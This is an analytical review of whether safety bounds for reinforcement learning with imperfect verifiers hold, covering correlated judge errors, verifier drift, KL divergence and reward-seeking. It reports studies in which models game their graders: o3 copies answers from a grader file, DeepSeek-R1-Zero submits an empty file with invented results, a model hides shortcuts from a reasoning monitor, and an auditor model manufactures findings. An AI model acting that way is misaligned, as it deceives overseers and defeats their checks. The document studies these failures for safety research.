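The theory of random errors assumes that mistakes are independent, so they average out over many samples. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on groups of answers like those GRPO uses. Qwen2.5-1.5B generated eight answers to each of 24,998 maths questions, and rule-based checkers scored them. Errors on two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for correlated errors in an ensemble, eight answers count as only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.66, which makes eight answers equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

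The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.59 for symbolic expressions and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that can't parse one way of writing an expression will fail on every answer written that way, which would produce this pattern. But differences between questions could also produce it. For example, if a checker errs 90% of the time on one question in ten and never on the others, independently for each answer, the correlation over all questions is 0.89. Xin doesn't try to separate the two explanations. Under either one, most of the noise corrections describe the errors poorly, because they use a single pair of error rates for all questions. People labelled only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 answers, so the correlation must rest mainly on automatic judgements of which verdicts were wrong.

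The damage to training may still be small. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the results for a whole group did less harm than reversing them for single answers. Xin recalculated GRPO's advantages under four rule-based checkers and found that switching from one checker to another reversed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. This comparison can't detect mistakes that all four checkers share.

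Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding similar judges could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

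People often disagree on these questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. But Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two answers, as a reward model does. This is direct evidence against treating agreement between models as a sign that a reward is accurate.

### Do error rates stay the same as the policy improves?

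In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right solution, its signal strength J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. Since the data needed under random noise grows as $1/J^2$, training on the stronger model's answers would then need 16 times as many samples.

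Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The comparison uses problems on which every model made at least one mistake, so the difference isn't simply due to stronger models failing only on harder problems. Using a better verifier helped only partly. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier on answers from strong models.

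These figures compare different models, while the bounds concern one model as it trains. Gupta and Joshi review evidence from training. In one run, the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share it marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and neither did the unit tests in Zhang's experiment.

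Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for checkers with a trusted answer key. Drift could also go the other way, since Xin cites evidence that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, which format their answers in more varied ways. Drift in either direction would invalidate a correction based on error rates measured before training.

### How small are the errors?

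Gupta and Joshi also collect measured error rates. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Verifier and task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, altered solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
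| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Checkers' error rates depend heavily on the task and the settings. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in maths but 42% to 65% in general science. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the correct one.

Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. The original MBPP tests pass 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject, although Zhang found that only about half of those are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an attacker searching for loopholes found a wrong patch that passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks with a loophole, so it doesn't measure how often the tests wrongly accept an ordinary model's patch. Tests written by language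 models instead err by rejecting correct patches. In one audit, 61.9% of them were defective in this way.

J is positive in every row of the table, so if the errors were random, all five verifiers would lead training in the right direction. The other bounds have much stricter requirements. A verifier that scores 0 or 1 has an error of 1 on any answer it misjudges, so the $2e$ bound allows a regret of 2, which rules nothing out.

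The bounds based on average error do little better. If half of the base policy's answers are right, the rule-based checker misjudges 5.2% of all answers, a root-mean-square error of 0.23. The chi-squared bound then allows a gap of 0.23 between proxy and true reward even before training changes the policy. For the language-model verifier on MATH-500, it allows a gap of 0.50.

If the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer, the true reward is at least the proxy reward for every policy, however far training moves it. But finding no false positives on one set of answers doesn't show that the checker never produces them. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy could exploit that on any such problem.

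Model judges' error rates on ordinary answers can be a very poor guide to their error rates on unusual ones. Replacing the answer with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase gave average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### How far does training move a model?

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the KL divergence between a trained model and its starting point, or even whether they penalise it. Xin notes that GRPO typically includes a KL penalty, but several of the experiments described earlier, including those of Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues, left it out. Developers have a reason to omit the penalty if it reduces performance. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to attribute outcomes to their causes, reports that adding a KL penalty to the best training recipe lowered the share of test cases solved from 75.7%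 to 72.4%. This is a single test on one task, so it shows only that the penalty can reduce performance.

Even a small movement per token adds up over a long answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Suppose training changes the model's predictions by an average of 0.1 nats per token. The divergences add, so an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers, has a KL divergence of 100 nats. A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from its base policy, so the quantilizer that moves equally far has

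$$q = e^{-100} \approx 4\times10^{-44}.$$

The bound guarantees that no harm is more than $2.7\times10^{43}$ times as likely under the trained policy as under the base policy. For this to keep the probability of a disaster below 1%, the base policy's probability of causing it would have to be less than one in $10^{45}$, which no test could establish.

The chi-squared bound is no better. Because the logarithm is concave, $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the bound multiplies the proxy's root-mean-square error by at least $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. In the three-answer example, the best KL-penalised policy was about 2 nats from the base policy. That would average 0.002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, or 0.0002 over 10,000.

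The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because much of the divergence could be harmless. A model that adopts a new tone or layout might diverge by dozens of nats without changing anything an overseer cares about. If the true reward of a maths answer depends only on the final number, the bounds can use the divergence between the two policies' distributions over that number and ignore the wording. That divergence is never larger than the divergence for the full text and may be far smaller. But this requires knowing which features the true reward depends on. If overseers group programs only by whether they finish the task, a program that also deletes the user's files falls into the same group as one that doesn't.

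The scale of current training makes small changes to the policy less likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) includes a chart in which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. For one recent model, Beam, reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as the initial training on text. Computing time doesn't measure KL divergence, but developers are unlikely to use so much of it on training that barely changes the policy.

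### Who could check the base policy and the true reward?

The developer is best placed to check the base policy because it has the earlier versions of the model. An outside auditor would need access to those versions, the training prompts and the verifier's verdicts. Either could sample the base policy's answers, pay experts to score them, and use the results to estimate how much the oversight signal overestimates the true reward on average, how closely the two correlate, and how often known harms occur.

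Auditing the base policy's answers works for common harms but not for rare ones. To be 95% confident that the base policy causes a particular harm at most once in a million uses, overseers would have to audit about three million answers and find no cases of it.

It is also unclear which model should count as the base. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of generating answers, scoring them and optimising the model. In some recipes, developers train several specialist models and then combine their skills in one final model. If each of five rounds kept harm within ten times the level of the round before, the final model could be 100,000 times as harmful as the original model. A guarantee for the last round alone limits harm only relative to the model that entered that round, which may already have learned to exploit scoring errors.

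The true reward is measurable where a task has a definite answer that the policy can't see. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores agents this way, by recomputing results on hidden data outside the agent's working environment. The true reward is much harder to measure where competent people disagree. Even 100 opinions on each of Kohli's questions yield only a majority view, and there may be no data yet on the effects of advice over several years. Replacing the experts with a panel of models brings back the correlated errors.

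### Do frontier models look for errors?

Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up code. Every task had both an honest solution and shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps, compared with about eight for the honest solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

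Rates of such behaviour ranged from 0% to 13.9% on the standard tasks and from 1.2% to 22.3% on harder versions with the same shortcuts:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then had reinforcement learning, while V3 had mainly supervised training. Comparing them suggests that reinforcement learning made exploits more common, though the models differ in other ways. Even a fairly good base policy offers little protection. With V3 as its base, a 0.01-quantilizer could exploit the standard tasks up to 60% of the time without violating its guarantee.

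The rates don't directly measure lost reward, because Thaman counts a run as an exploit even if its answer is right. They may also be too low, because a manual check of 50 runs that the detector had cleared found no missed exploits, but up to 6% of such runs could still contain one. The rates also don't transfer to other settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 text games, found that a newer model's behaviour with one kind of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling rates from different tests for similar reasons.

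A model may find an exploit by chance or by looking for what the grader would accept, and its exploit rate doesn't distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this difference with versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles, and the size of the difference measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

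The difference grew during training, while the influence of the other authorities stayed roughly flat. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also had much more effect on its honesty, measured by whether it kept a promise to its supervisor, late in training than early on. The method also gave a sensible result on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, where the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the o3 run included no safety training, so these results don't show how strongly any released model seeks reward.

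A policy's tendency to reason about its grader matters more for the bounds than any single exploit. Such a policy can work out a new exploit for a question it has never seen, without having to find it by chance, and error rates from earlier questions won't reveal this. Audits also become less reliable, because they depend on the policy behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

More varied training may make models more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning, which implies that, for a fixed amount of compute, variety favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while exploiting a particular loophole helps only in the environment that contains it. *Physics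 of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Lambert puts current training at about a million environments. Neither result proves that frontier models will become reward-seekers, but both give a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training grows.

Penalties for cheating can also teach a model to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, even though the policy had moved towards behaviour that the signal misjudges.

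Attempts to produce such behaviour don't always succeed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how cheating emerges. It reports that reinforcement learning produced less cheating than expected, and the researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to the next. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four games designed to contain them. Whether models learn to cheat evidently depends a great deal on the model and the environment.

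### Are the bounds too pessimistic to use?

Worst-case bounds are arguably a poor guide to real training, because training rarely finds the worst policy a bound allows. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, a trait's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with reward, a relation known in biology as the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this in small language models and notes that a trait can't spread if no available answer displays it. In the three-answer example, good answers at first gain probability about 70 times as fast as the trick because they are more common. Together with Shang and colleagues' result on improbable answers, this explains why so many runs with flawed verifiers end well.

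An improvement in true reward after one training run doesn't show that a longer run will also improve it. If each training step multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, the number of steps corresponds to $1/b$ in the KL-penalised policy. True reward in the example then peaks and declines, and a run 2.2 times as long as the best one ends with lower true reward than the base policy. Large runs also have far more chances to find rare exploits. The reinforcement learning for Beam used more than 100 million attempts, according to Lambert.

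Another defence is that an empty bound can still rank methods. The theory correctly suggested that penalties on occupancy measures would work better than penalties on actions, and that a chi-squared penalty would be less sensitive to a badly chosen weight than a KL penalty. A developer can use these rankings without trusting the bounds' numerical values. But a smaller upper limit on the damage doesn't imply less damage. In the running example, halving the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the shortfall allowed by the bound more than seven times as large, yet the policy earns more true reward. So the rankings are hypotheses that still need testing against the true reward.

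Developers can also repair the signal. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and added stricter checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of successful runs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) repaired a reward during development. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under two rewards that scored each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or assert conclusions it hadn't established. A reward that compared pairs of investigations was less vulnerable to this, and including harmless models in the training kept false alarms rare.

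Repairs of this kind are probably the most useful thing a developer can do, but they improve the guarantees only slightly. In Thaman's test, the exploit rate fell by a factor of eight. If the average overestimate fell by the same factor, a quantilizer could use a $1/q$ eight times as large, which allows $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats, of extra movement. At 0.1 nats per token, that covers 21 more tokens. The test also used models that had already finished training, so it doesn't show what a policy would find if it trained for weeks against the repaired environment.

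A repair could do much more if it eliminated a class of false positives instead of making them rarer. Formal proof comes closest, since a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a reward that used Lean to check the policy's majority answer did almost as well as the correct answer key, with an average score of 35.40 compared with 35.56. The remaining weakness is the translation of the problem into formal language. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or had loopholes. A policy can prove such a statement without solving the intended problem.

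### How each assumption fares

| Assumption | Bound that needs it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are random, given whether the answer is right | No regret if J is positive | Correlation of 0.53 within groups (Xin); nine judges worth 2.2 votes (Kohli) | Fails for real verifiers, often with little damage |
| Error rates stay constant | Predicted speed of learning; noise corrections | Wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17% for a stronger model (Zhou and colleagues) | Doubtful for model judges; hardly measured for answer keys |
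| The proxy is close to the truth on every answer | $2e$ bound | Rule checkers, unit tests and judges all accept some wrong answers (Gupta and Joshi) | Fails |
| The average error is small | Quantilizer and chi-squared bounds | Error rates from 0% to 39% (Gupta and Joshi) | Good enough for learning, usually too large for a guarantee |
| The policy stays near the base policy | Quantilizer, chi-squared and KL bounds | Few published values; 0.1 nats per token gives 100 nats in 1,000 tokens | Probably fails for long answers |
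| The base policy is safe | Every bound on the shortfall or on harm | Exploit rate of 0.6% in a model without extensive reinforcement learning (Thaman) | Checkable for common harms, not for rare ones |
| Overseers can measure the true reward on a sample | Any bound with an estimated error or correlation | Hidden recomputation works for tasks with definite answers (Thaman) | Holds for such tasks, unsolved where people disagree |
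| The policy doesn't seek out errors | Random-error results; budgets for total bias | o3 sided more with its grader as training went on (Højmark and colleagues) | Fails in some training runs; strength in released models unknown |
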